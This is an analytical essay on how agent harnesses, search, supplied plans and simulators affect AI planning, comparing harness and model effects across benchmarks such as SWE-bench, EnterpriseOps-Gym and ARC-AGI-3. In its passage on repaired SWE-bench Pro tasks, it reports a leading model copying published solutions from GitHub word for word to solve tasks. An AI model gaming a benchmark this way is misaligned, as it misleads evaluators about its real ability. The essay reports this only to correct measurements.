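A player forfeited by attempting an illegal move or causing an error, so the backgammon and chess results are almost no evidence about planning. Connect Four is much better evidence, because Gemini nearly always made legal moves there and still lost every game to a search that used a simulator written by the same model. The model evidently knew the rules well enough to write them down but couldn't use them well when choosing moves directly.

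A simulator can pass its tests and still be unreliable. The backgammon simulator got 99.93% of test transitions right, but the system using it lost more than 90% of its games against the same search with the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues say the two versions play similarly well in all the games, which doesn't match their backgammon figures, and they don't explain the losses.

Small errors in a simulator can have large effects. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) showed this with a small board game that had an added tie-break rule. The rule decided only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. A simulator without the rule passed every test and was right about at least 98% of the positions the search visited. Yet an agent without the rule scored 40.4% against an opponent with it, compared with 49.5% when both had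 it.

If a rule comes up in a fraction r of random games, a test on N random games misses it with probability

(1 − r)ᴺ

When r is 2.5%, a sample of five games misses the rule 88% of the time, and a sample of a hundred misses it 8% of the time. But showing the model more examples didn't help. The GPT-5-family models included the rule if the written instructions mentioned it, but didn't work it out from examples. Changing who played the test games was more useful. In another game, a faulty program passed a test on 2,000 random games, but failed when Aguilar Martín replaced one of them with a game by a competent player. This is a single-author preprint on small games, but the problem probably applies more widely, because a good search reaches situations that random testing rarely does.

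Models write less accurate simulators for harder games. For the card game gin rummy, Gemini's code got only about 75% of test transitions right after 500 calls to the model. In *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), models wrote simulators for Atari video games from records of play and a file of background information, such as wall positions. Before each move, the simulator predicts where the player would end up after holding each available action for a fraction of a second, and a language model chooses from these previews. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze game, the preview of the chosen action was exactly right 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an earlier system in the same harness.

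The agent reached five of the game's eight subgoals with help from the harness, which returned it to its last confirmed subgoal whenever the game reset or the agent stopped making progress. The simulator looks ahead by only a single held action, so the language model still has to do any longer planning. Dong and colleagues treat the connection between accurate previews and success as a correlation.

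Murphy (2026), in *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*, says reliable simulators are hard to learn for complex text games. Murphy, who also worked on the Google DeepMind study, suggests writing only part of a simulator, a program that checks whether a proposed move is legal. With this check, Gemini 2.5 Flash made only legal moves in 145 games and beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games. The check doesn't look ahead, so this is another case of a harness improving scores by preventing execution errors.

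### What a search needs

A search needs a manageable number of options, a good enough transition model (a way of predicting the next state), an estimate of each outcome's value, and a way to try actions without real consequences.

With ten options at each of six steps, the tree has 10⁶ = 1,000,000 leaves. If evaluating each leaf takes a one-second model call, a full search takes about eleven and a half days for a single decision. With three options per step, the tree has only 729 leaves and the search takes about twelve minutes. But the model then has to include the right action among its three proposals at every step. If it does so 95% of the time at each step, the tree contains the best path only about 74% of the time.

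The number of options is much larger when each step is a piece of text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token steps. A harness therefore has to rely on a few samples, and Sharon warns that a model asked to list several options often produces variations on the same few ideas. Different sequences of steps can also produce the same result. Six independent edits to a program can be made in 720 different orders, and a search that doesn't check for duplicates will evaluate the same result repeatedly. Sharon finds that for shallow tasks with predictable results, existing systems tend to use best-first search, which always extends the most promising branch. For deeper tasks, they tend to use methods like MCTS.

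Prediction errors also accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly 90% of the time, it gets six predictions in a row right only 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time. The search makes this worse by choosing the branch that looks best. Suppose ten branches are all dead ends, and the simulation has a 10% chance of wrongly showing a success for each. There is a 65% chance that at least one will show a false success, and if one does, the search will pick it. Considering more branches makes this mistake more likely. Replanning after every action limits the damage, because the harness replaces its prediction with the real state, but it can't undo an irreversible first step.

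Estimating value can be just as hard. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini write functions that score unfinished games, but these helped in only two of the ten games. In the others, the search did as well without them. It could instead play the games to the end with random moves and use the results, which takes little compute in a simulated board game but is impossible in most jobs.

### Work without explicit rules

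The evidence above largely supports the objection that search works best where someone can write down the rules, and that most work isn't like that. FLARE had the true transition function, the game-playing systems had written rules or special training, and the Atari agent could return to a saved position. The results got worse as the rules became harder to state.

A model can sometimes work out the rules a search needs as it goes along, without being given them. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra had to discover the games' rules, and it wrote its own search programs for them. These games are still small, self-contained worlds.

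Programming meets some of the conditions unusually well. A harness can copy a repository, try a different design in each copy and run the tests, so it doesn't need to predict what the code will do. An agent migrating a database could likewise delete the backup in a copy and find out that the migration then fails. Estimating a design's value is harder, because passing today's tests doesn't show whether the design will be easy to extend in a month. Myopic agents go wrong on decisions like this, whose consequences appear slowly.

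Searching ahead is harder on websites. A harness could estimate the value of each click by running 40 continuations from the same point, as Luo and colleagues did in their simulated shop, but a page with ten links would take 400 continuations for one decision. On a real website, the agent can't undo a purchase 400 times, so the harness would need a model of the site. Business decisions are harder still, because the outcome often depends on how customers or competitors react. A language model can guess their reactions, but there is no quick way to check the guesses, and a search would favour whichever plan benefited most from a wrong guess.

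A harness can make such problems more manageable by searching over larger steps. The research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study used only part of their six days and their budget. Their harness could have had them spend a day on each of two approaches and continue with the better one. This search would have only two branches, and it would need no simulator because the agents would do the actual work. However, a person or program would have to judge after one day which approach would produce the better paper after six.

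## Plans supplied from outside, and whose planning counts

A harness doesn't need to search for a plan if a person or another program has already written one. If an agent avoids a trap by following such a plan, the necessary foresight may have come from that person or program rather than from the model.

### Elicitation, assistance and substitution

Help from a harness can leave the model with all of the planning, some of it or none:

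- Elicitation brings out an ability that the model already has. The harness adds no knowledge of the task and makes none of the choices.
- Assistance supplies some of the information or does some of the work, but the model still makes choices with later consequences.
- Substitution means that another component makes those choices, and the model only passes them on or carries them out.

In the A/B example, the instruction "consider what each action leads to" is elicitation, a list of the rewards at both steps is assistance, and "take B" is substitution. The agent may end with 11 in all three cases, so replacing one part of the system at a time is a better test than the score.

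Suppose a harness sends each position in a chess game to a chess engine, and the model announces the engine's move. This harness substitutes the engine's planning for the model's. A few lines of code could replace the model without weakening the play, but removing the engine would reduce the play to the model's own level. The harness compensates for short-sighted planning in the system, which no longer falls into traps, but not in the model, which would make the same bad moves as before if it had to choose them itself.

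A model that writes its own search program, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3, is a harder case. The sandbox that ran its programs contained no search method for the games, and a weaker model would probably have written worse programs, so this is close to elicitation, although the lookahead happened outside the model. In the Connect Four experiment, people supplied the search method and Gemini wrote only the simulator, so "assistance" is a better description. Neither result shows that the model can look ahead within a single call. The program should count as part of an agent's planning if the question is what the agent can do with a code tool, but not if the question is what happens inside the network.

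The same help can also fall into different categories for different users. Whoever wrote a pilot's checklist worked out that a switch in the wrong position before take-off causes trouble an hour later. An experienced pilot knows this too, and uses the list to avoid slips. A novice who sets the switches without knowing why is relying on the checklist writer's foresight. So we can't classify a harness just by reading its code, because the category depends on what the model could have done without it. One check is to give the model a task that the harness doesn't cover and see whether it can work out a sensible order of steps, as an experienced pilot often can and a novice can't.

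### Expert plans for office work

The largest gains from supplied plans come from *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a test of office work developed by the software company ServiceNow and its academic partners. It consists of 1,150 tasks, such as updating a support case and notifying the customer, in simulated business software. Experts needed about nine steps per task on average. An agent succeeds only if the final state of the database passes every check, including checks for unwanted side effects. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, completed 37.4% of the tasks.

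The researchers then supplied plans in three of the hardest areas. Three weaker models received a plan written by either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a human expert. Sonnet worked from either its own plan or a human one. The table leaves out Qwen3-30B, whose results were similar to those of Qwen3-4B.

| Model | Plan | Customer service | IT service | Human resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 3.8% | 5.6% | 7.1% |
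| Qwen3-4B | Sonnet's | 16.8% | 12.2% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Human | 37.2% | 23.3% | 36.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | None | 7.1% | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | Sonnet's | 19.6% | 18.1% | 17.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | Human | 42.2% | 29.1% | 34.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 16.7% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Its own | 27.4% | 22.2% | 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Human | 55.7% | 33.3% | 56.5% |

Human plans added 14 to 35 percentage points for the weaker models, and 39 points for Sonnet in customer service. The models could therefore carry out the steps well enough on the tasks they solved only with a plan. Qwen3-4B could make the tool calls needed for about a third of the customer service tasks, but it almost never combined them without a plan.

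Sonnet's own plans are a case of elicitation, because it was given no new information about the task. Writing a plan before acting raised its completion rate by 5 to 11 points. The human plans come closer to substitution, and with them Qwen3-4B did about as well as the much larger Kimi-K2. But the model still mattered, since Sonnet completed far more tasks than either of them with human plans.

Malay and colleagues conclude that planning is the main bottleneck and that even small models can execute a plan faithfully. They also found that adding up to 15 irrelevant tools did not lower Sonnet's score, which suggests that choosing tools was not the problem. But their conclusion goes somewhat too far, because even with a human plan, Sonnet failed 44% of the customer service tasks and 67% of the IT tasks. In all three areas, the human plans removed fewer than half of its failures.

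The plans also supplied knowledge of the tasks and policies, in addition to foresight. The annotators had carried out the tasks themselves before writing the plans, and they explained which company policies applied at each step. In one example, an agent has to attach a help article to a support case and email the customer. It labels the article "resolution" where the policy requires "suggested". It also fails to find the customer's address, which it could have reached by going from the case to a contact and then to a user record. A good plan prevents both errors, but neither is a myopic trap, because neither choice trades a later benefit for an earlier one. The gain therefore reflects everything the expert knew that the model had missed, including but not limited to foresight.

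Newer models do better than older ones even without such plans. In July, the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version of the test, and Claude Fable 5 completed 51% of the tasks. It passed 79% of the individual checks, so many of its failed runs were probably nearly right.

### Controlling for the extra text

A plan makes the prompt longer, and that alone might change how a model behaves. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) controlled for this in tau2-bench, where agents handle customer requests for a simulated shop. The agent received either a plan for the specific task or words from the shop's policy in random order, cut or repeated to match the plan's length.

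Across 265 matched pairs of runs, the plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points. The 90% interval is 1.15 to 13.36, so the effect is probably real but could be very small. The effect also depends on which models are in the sample. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen Turbo each gained about 13 points, Doubao Pro gained 4 and Kimi lost 1. Without either DeepSeek or Qwen, the interval includes zero.

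The gain was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 on the simpler ones. We would expect this pattern if the plans helped with planning, but the comparison was exploratory, and the cutoff between simple and complex tasks was only about four actions.

Shuffled words control for length but not for readability, so a clear plan for some other task would have been a stricter control. The study also has no record of how much the plans' writer knew about the solutions, so the plans may contain information that the agent could have found only by acting.

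Some of the models also wrote plans that worked about as well as the supplied ones. Qwen's success rate was 17 points higher with its own plan than with shuffled text, and 3 points higher than with the supplied plan, though the 3-point difference could easily be chance. For Qwen, elicitation might account for the whole benefit. The other three models did worse with their own plans than with the supplied ones, but those differences could also be chance.

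An agent that succeeds with a plan may have ignored it and done what it would have done anyway. *The Default Trap* (2026) describes a check that starts from a point where the agent can usefully look up two things in either order. The agent runs twice with one plan, twice with a copy that differs only in the passage about priority, and once with no plan. If it acts the same way in all five runs, its agreement with one of the plans is no evidence that the plan influenced it.

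### Procedures for a whole class of tasks

An expert can also write one procedure for many similar tasks. *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (Hsiao, Roberts and Smith, 2025) does this with hierarchical task networks, a method from classical planning. A network splits a task into subtasks, and splits those further until the agent can carry out each one directly. For a trip, it might list the outbound flight, the return flight and the accommodation, in that order. The harness gives the model one subtask at a time and moves on only when a second model call confirms that the result meets a written condition.

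The foresight is in the order of the subtasks. Without the network, a model might reserve a restaurant before the flight's arrival time is known, and then have to undo the reservation. The network prevents this even if the model never takes arrival times into account.

Hsiao and colleagues expect the split to help if

P(whole task) < P(subtask 1) · P(subtask 2) · … · P(subtask n)

where each P is the model's probability of success. Suppose a model completes a whole task 30% of the time. If it completes each of four subtasks 80% of the time, splitting raises its chance to 0.8⁴ = 41%. If it completes each one only 70% of the time, the chance falls to 24%. The authors argue that a subtask's probability should rise because the model sees a shorter, more relevant context.

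They tested the system on four kinds of problem. With networks written by people, models with 20 or 70 billion parameters outperformed a 120-billion-parameter model that had no network. Networks written by a language model also improved overall performance, but by less and with mixed results. The knowledge that people put into the networks therefore seems to help, beyond the benefit of working in small pieces. Unlike a plan for one particular trip, this knowledge can be reused for other trips, but not for a new kind of problem.

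### A strategy guide that added little

Expert advice does not always help this much. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card game about exploring a wilderness. That part has 21 possible objectives. When the models received all the advice that one experienced player could think of, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives than without it, and remained far below the expert's 20.

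Part of the explanation may be that general advice leaves most decisions to the model. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert deals with threats first and loses about 0.6 cards per round to damage, which allows about 15 rounds a day. Without the guide, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 often pursued objectives and took the damage, losing 2.1 cards per round and getting about 7.7 rounds. Random play loses 3.5 cards per round and gets 5.3 rounds. This looks a lot like a myopic trap, since progress on an objective now can mean several fewer rounds later, and a player who knows that damage is bad can still misjudge that trade-off on every turn.

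The guide itself was another weakness. Epoch AI later replaced it with one that recommends a specific deck and gives explicit steps, and says the new guide had a larger effect, but not how large. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, changing when the harness condenses old context also raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, which is about as much as the original guide did.

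A small gain from a supplied plan is therefore hard to interpret. The plan may have left out the difficult decisions, or the model may have not used it, failed to carry it out, or already been able to produce it without help. The Tower of Hanoi results were ambiguous in the same way until MAKER showed that a model could carry out a method it was given.

Epoch AI's latest results are better. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median human participant on average. Some models also now benefit from their own notes. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, whereas the gains Epoch AI measured in July were around zero or negative. These notes are a plan the model writes for itself, so this gain is closer to elicitation than the gain from an expert's guide is.

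### A planner with almost no language model

In most experiments, the harness's planning is hard to separate from the model's. Jung and Son (2026) avoided this problem in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* by building a harness that can play without a language model and adding the model last.

Their test is a version of Battleship. The player has 40 shots to find 14 ship cells on an 8-by-8 board and may ask up to 15 questions about where the ships are. The observations are noisy, with an error rate of 10%. The harness has four layers, and each row of the table keeps the layers above it:

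| Layer | What it does | Games won | Questions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Maintains 500 guesses about the ships' positions and fires at the likeliest cell | 50.0% | 0 |
| Planning | Simulates shots and questions one step ahead and prefers those that should narrow down the guesses most | 74.1% | 11.9 |
| Reflection, switched off | Makes no changes | 57.4% | 8.0 |
| Reflection, switched on | Changes the strategy by fixed rules when predictions keep failing | 55.6% | 8.0 |
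| Model revisions | Lets a small language model choose the change | 53.7% | 8.9 |

The belief layer chooses greedily, so it never asks a question, which can't hit a ship. The planning layer will give up a shot now to get better shots later, and it raised the win rate by 24 points without any language model. This gain is purely substitution, since there was no model whose planning could have improved.

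Some of the 24 points may come from the extra information rather than the planning. Jung and Son reply that the simulation chooses and times each question, but they did not test a player that asks questions at random moments. They also say the 95% intervals for the two win rates don't overlap, but the published intervals overlap slightly (37.1% to 62.9% and 61.1% to 83.9%). A difference of 13 games out of 54 would still be unlikely to arise by chance if the games were independent.

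The harness called the language model on only 4.3% of turns. The model's revisions raised a measure of targeting accuracy from 0.552 to 0.557, but the system won one fewer game than it did with the fixed rules. Jung and Son conclude that the model's role in this harness is small.

That conclusion depends on the order of the layers. If two components can each do the same job, whichever comes second will seem to contribute nothing. The conclusion also depends on the model, a small version of Gemma 4. Without any of the layers, GPT-5-mini won 77.8% of its games, GPT-5-nano won 29.6%, and two models without special training in reasoning won none. A good enough model could therefore do without the planning layer on this board.

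### When more structure hurts

The Battleship win rate dropped from 74.1% to 57.4% when Jung and Son added the reflection layer, even though the layer was switched off. It came with different rules for when to ask questions, and the player asked fewer questions. Adding a component can therefore lower performance through side effects on the rest of the harness.

A longer plan can do harm too, because every supplied step is another thing to get wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, describe the trade-off for a harness that supplies the first m stages of a task and leaves the rest to the agent:

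F(m) = m·c + κ(L − m·s)

F is the negative logarithm of the probability of success, so lower is better. L is the length of the task and s is the length of a stage. c is the negative logarithm of the probability of completing one supplied stage, and κ is the negative logarithm of the probability of finishing the remainder alone. Another stage is worth adding only if it reduces κ by more than c.

Suppose the agent completes each supplied stage 95% of the time (the figures are invented):

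| Supplied stages | Completes them | Finishes the rest alone | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 65% | 62% |
| 2 | 90% | 75% | 68% |
| 3 | 86% | 80% | 69% |
| 4 | 81% | 82% | 67% |

The best harness here supplies only three stages. Supplying the fourth would make the remaining work slightly easier, but not enough to offset the added risk. Wang, Li and colleagues call this partial harnessing.

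Their evidence from real tasks is limited. On 32 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents at a computer's command line, one model wrote workflows of one to ten steps and another carried them out. The success rate peaked at six steps. But the agent tried each task only once per workflow length, so the exact position of the peak could easily be due to chance.

The comparison between a partial and a full harness covers only one task, designing a schedule for processing requests. Given a detailed workflow for the whole task, the agent kept revising intermediate decisions and never finished, but it succeeded when given only the first three steps. But the benchmark's official results show that GLM-5, the model that carried out the workflows in the 32-task test, already solved this task 80% of the time. So the case suggests that a full plan can hinder the agent, but it doesn't show that the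 three-step plan helped. The other tests of partial harnessing used simulated agents that add random numbers until they reach a target.

Guidance can also call for more than the evidence supports. In another of their experiments, a model had to analyse a chart using a truncated version of the underlying data. As the harness added general demands on the analysis, the share of answers with unsupported claims rose from about 20% to nearly 90%. With instructions to respect the limits of the data, the share stayed around 35%.

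The office tasks provide stronger evidence against splitting up the work. Malay and colleagues had Sonnet write a plan, divide it into subtasks and give each to a separate agent. In customer service, Sonnet completed 16.2% of tasks this way, compared with 27.4% when a single agent followed the plan and 16.7% with no plan. In human resources, it also did worse with the split than with no plan. The researchers think the split broke up sequences in which each step depends on the state left by earlier steps. In tau2-bench, a harness that combined plans with memory, repairs and other controls succeeded in 35.9% of runs, compared with 48.1% for plans alone. However, Zhang, Xu and Chen had fewer runs of the full harness and did not match them to the plan-only runs.

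More structure can help. In the software engineering tests of *Beyond the Model*, a harness that combined structured tools, delegation and written procedures raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.88 to 50.25, more than any of the components did alone. The right amount of structure probably depends on the model as well as the task. In simulations by Wang, Li and colleagues, stronger agents did best with fewer supplied stages, because they could finish more of the task on their own.

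## Changing the harness against changing the model

The experiments described so far mostly changed one part of a harness at a time. Developers and benchmark makers often make a cruder comparison, replacing the whole harness or the whole model to see which changes the score more. Published comparisons differ on which matters more. Even a large harness effect would not show that good software can make up for a model's myopic planning, because the effect may have nothing to do with planning.

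### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Researchers can run one model in several harnesses, or several models in one harness. Doing both produces a grid of scores. Zhang and colleagues built such a grid to support their Binding Constraint Thesis, published in May 2026. They argue that for long tasks and leading models of similar strength, the choice of harness often affects the score at least as much as the choice of model.

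Three models each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software bugs, twice in each of three harnesses. The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The minimal harness has no retries or checks and never shortens the context. The improved harness shortens the context, simplifies the tool descriptions and retries failed tool calls. The full harness also checks each step, detects repeated actions and can go back to an earlier state.

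If B(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H, the researchers define

HV(M) = Var_H[B(M, H)]

MV(H) = Var_M[B(M, H)]

where Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. HV measures how much the scores in a row of the table vary, and MV how much the scores in a column vary. HV averages 18.48 and MV averages 2.37, so by this measure the harness made 7.8 times as much difference as the model.

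The design made a high ratio likely. Zhang and colleagues picked models with nearly equal positions on a coding leaderboard and harnesses that range from bare to well equipped. This fairly tests a claim about similar models, but three good harnesses would probably have produced a lower ratio, and the researchers don't claim that 7.8 holds in general. They also report that two models swapped places in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. However, eight of the nine gaps between models in the same harness were 3 points or less, so some of these swaps may well be due to chance.

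Zhang and colleagues also collect larger differences from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a smaller selection of the same bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in SWE-Agent, a harness for software engineering, and 34% in a generalist harness. GPT-5 solved 46% in the first and 12% in the second, and o4-mini's score differed by nearly 48 points. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. But different teams built these harnesses with different budgets, so the gaps don't show which features were responsible.

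Zhang and colleagues use control theory to explain such gaps. In their account, the model only proposes actions, and the harness provides the feedback that lets the system detect and correct errors. They argue that a better model can't make up for missing feedback. This is convincing for errors that produce a signal, such as a failed command, but a myopic trap may produce no signal until it is too late. In the A/B example, an agent that takes A receives the expected reward of 5, so a harness that checks for anomalies finds nothing to correct.

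None of the three harnesses in the grid simulates alternatives or supplies a plan. The researchers attribute the gains to less noise in the loop and to better checking and recovery, which mainly help with execution errors.

### Comparisons in which the harness mattered less

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) presents a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro and uses it to test a similar grid of models and harnesses. Three models with publicly available weights attempted all 642 tasks in three harnesses. The first, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

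| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

In the researchers' analysis, tasks accounted for 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, models for 2.7%, and harnesses for only 0.3%. Most of the remaining 65% was variation from run to run on the same task. The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi.

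Another study from October reached a similar result on much harder tasks. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) slowed down web applications made up of many small services and had agents speed them up again. An agent's score is the percentage of the added delay that it removes. They ran three models in three harnesses, three times on each of 65 tasks, and the best combination scored 42.0. The best model averaged 12.7 points more than the worst, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The best harness averaged only 3.3 points more than the worst, a difference that could be due to chance.

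The harness mattered even less in office work. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 tasks typical of junior investment bankers, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Human bankers needed five hours per task on average. Across three harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2 out of 100, and GPT-5.2 scored between 54.5 and 56.7. GPT-5.2's average time per task varied much more, from 16 to 30 minutes.

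These two models differ by only 1.5 to 3.8 points in any one harness, so this part of the study is better evidence that the harness mattered little than that the model mattered a lot. Scores rose significantly when bankers added formatting instructions and the conventions of their profession to the prompts. Like the expert plans for office work in the last section, these additions helped agents by giving them information that a general-purpose harness doesn't contain.

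### How both results can hold

The figures of 7.8 and 0.3% measure different things, so they are closer than they look. Dan and colleagues divide up the variance of single attempts, most of which comes from the tasks and from chance. Zhang and colleagues compare averages over many attempts, where much of that variation cancels out.

We can put both grids on the same scale. Attempts in Zhang and colleagues' grid succeeded about 58% of the time, and a yes-or-no outcome with that success rate has a variance of 0.58 · 0.42 = 0.244. The variance of the three harness averages is 0.0017, or about 0.7% of that. So the choice of harness can explain less than 1% of the variance even when one harness raises GLM-5.1's score by 13 points. The two grids differ more in how much variance the models explain, which is about 0.02% in Zhang and colleagues' grid and 2.7% in the other.

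This difference depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. On Zhang and colleagues' measure, models varied 4.6 times as much as harnesses in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 grid. Without Inkling, the weakest of the three, the ratio falls to 1.2. Similarly, if we exclude DeepSeek-V4-Pro from the web application study, where it did worst in every harness, the two remaining models differ by 3.4 points on average and the harnesses by up to 4.6.

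These recalculations support restricting the thesis to similar models, but they also reveal a weakness in the thesis. Zhang and colleagues concede that they have no independent test of similarity, because the leaderboards they rely on also depend on harnesses. If we drop every model that scores differently from the others, the harness will matter more almost by definition.

The range of harnesses matters just as much. OpenCode, Pi and mini-swe-agent are all competent tools for software repair. With each of them, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 failed to solve only about 15 to 28 of the 642 tasks, so a perfect harness could have added at most about four points. At the other extreme, a model may be unable to use its harness.

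In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) report such cases from November. They ran four small models, with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, in five harnesses on 18 tasks that required the agent to produce files. With the smallest model, Wang and Huang's own harness, Mingbird, scored 0.664 out of 1, while the other four harnesses scored between 0.012 and 0.186. The largest model scored 0.632 in OpenCode, so on this measure a better harness made up for a sixfold difference in size. Mingbird's score is unstable, though, and fell to 0.503 and 0.431 when they repeated the runs.

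Mingbird has a planning loop, but much of its advantage with the smallest model came from a rule that blocks repeated actions. Removing that rule alone lowered the score by 0.411 and left eight of the 18 tasks without any output. Many agents in the other harnesses ended their runs normally without writing any of the required files. The small models also had trouble writing replies in the format that mini-swe-agent accepts. Blocking a repeated action can free a stuck model, but the model still has to work out which of the other actions leads to the goal.

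How much a harness helps also depends on whether it supplies what the task requires. In the web application study, 49% of the attempts that scored zero made working, permitted changes that didn't reduce the delay. In one case, an agent looked at the main fault, a lock that made every request wait its turn during five quick lookups, but left it alone because each lookup was fast. Under heavy traffic, the waiting slowed the application by a factor of 141.

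The agent made this judgement greedily, considering one step and ignoring its effect on the whole system. But it lacked a measurement that a harness can easily provide. The researchers gave Qwen3.7-Max in Claude Code a profiling tool, which shows where a running program spends its time. The agent's score rose from 39.4 to 47.7, a larger gain than any switch between the three harnesses produced on average. They ran this version only once per task, so the gain needs replication. Still, it shows why similar scores in three general-purpose harnesses don't establish a limit on what a harness can contribute.

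Some of the older gaps between harnesses may also be measurement errors. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. They found that one leading model had copied published solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of them. A harness with web tools could therefore have scored higher on the old version by finding published solutions. The old grading program also failed correct repairs when it couldn't apply its tests to a file the agent had edited.

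### Whether better models need less help

*Beyond the Model* (September 2026) examines how harness gains change as models improve. On SWE-bench Verified, the harness OpenHands scored 13.6 points higher than mini-swe-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with Claude 4 Sonnet. OpenHands also removed a smaller share of the newer model's failures (16%, compared with 29% for the older model), so the stronger model having less room for improvement doesn't fully explain the smaller gain.

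The researchers then compared mini-swe-agent with OpenCode on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the oldest Qwen model to 2.67 with the newest. With the DeepSeek models, the lead was small at first, then larger, then small again (34.3% against 33.7% with the newest model). A weak model may be unable to use a complex harness, and a strong model can often fix a bug without one. But a 2.67-point lead is only eight tasks, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

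The pattern was different on more open-ended work, such as the ProgramBench benchmark, where the agent studies an existing program from the outside and writes its own version from scratch, which can take tens of thousands of lines. Only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode there. The researchers point out that bug fixing follows a fairly fixed routine, and that developers may have trained their models on it. In open-ended work, the model has to decide what to do with the extra tools, which takes a certain level of ability.

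The study also tested the components of a harness separately on ProgramBench:

| Component added to mini-swe-agent | Change with Qwen3.7-Max | Change with DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Specialist helper agents for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| General-purpose helper agents | Lower score | Lower score |
| Explicit planning | Small gain | Small gain |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |

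The planning component is a to-do list that the model writes and updates. It helps the model keep track of its steps but doesn't simulate their consequences, so its small gain is little evidence about lookahead. Compression hurt performance, which suggests that on long tasks an agent needs details that a summary leaves out.

One example comes closer to planning. While rebuilding the program jq, the agent in mini-swe-agent ran 133 small experiments on the original and passed 25% of the tests. With all the components, it ran 43 experiments and passed 68%. The researchers describe a common failure in which agents use up their budget on narrow early experiments and then have to rush the rest. A harness that discourages this may prevent a bad early choice without extending the model's own foresight. All the models in this study ran with reasoning mode off, so the results may not apply to how people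 normally use them.

Other evidence suggests that gains from the harness needn't shrink as models improve. Wang and Huang cite an experiment by Starace that tested three harnesses and five models on general assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, the most capable model gained the most, although Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the harness.

Some parts of a harness can become unnecessary even if harnesses as a whole do not. The Anthropic engineer mentioned at the start dropped context resets and sprints as models improved, but kept the planner. The dropped parts had helped the model stay on course during long sessions, so this is weak evidence that models had improved more at sustaining work than at deciding what to build.

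A higher score after removing a component doesn't prove that the model no longer needs it. Zhang and colleagues mention that the web company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%. The extra tools may have hurt performance from the start. To find out, a developer would have to test both the old and the new model without the component. If only the old model's score drops, the new model probably no longer needs the component.

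### Memory and planning in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case in which both the model and the harness made a very large difference. The benchmark gives players no instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that they have to explore each game, infer its rules from sparse feedback, recover from wrong assumptions and apply what they learned on one level to the next. People can solve every game, but the best AI model scored 0.50% when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026.

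| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's Standard harness | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness, run by OpenAI | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own harness | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard harness | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness | Semi-private | 99.9% |
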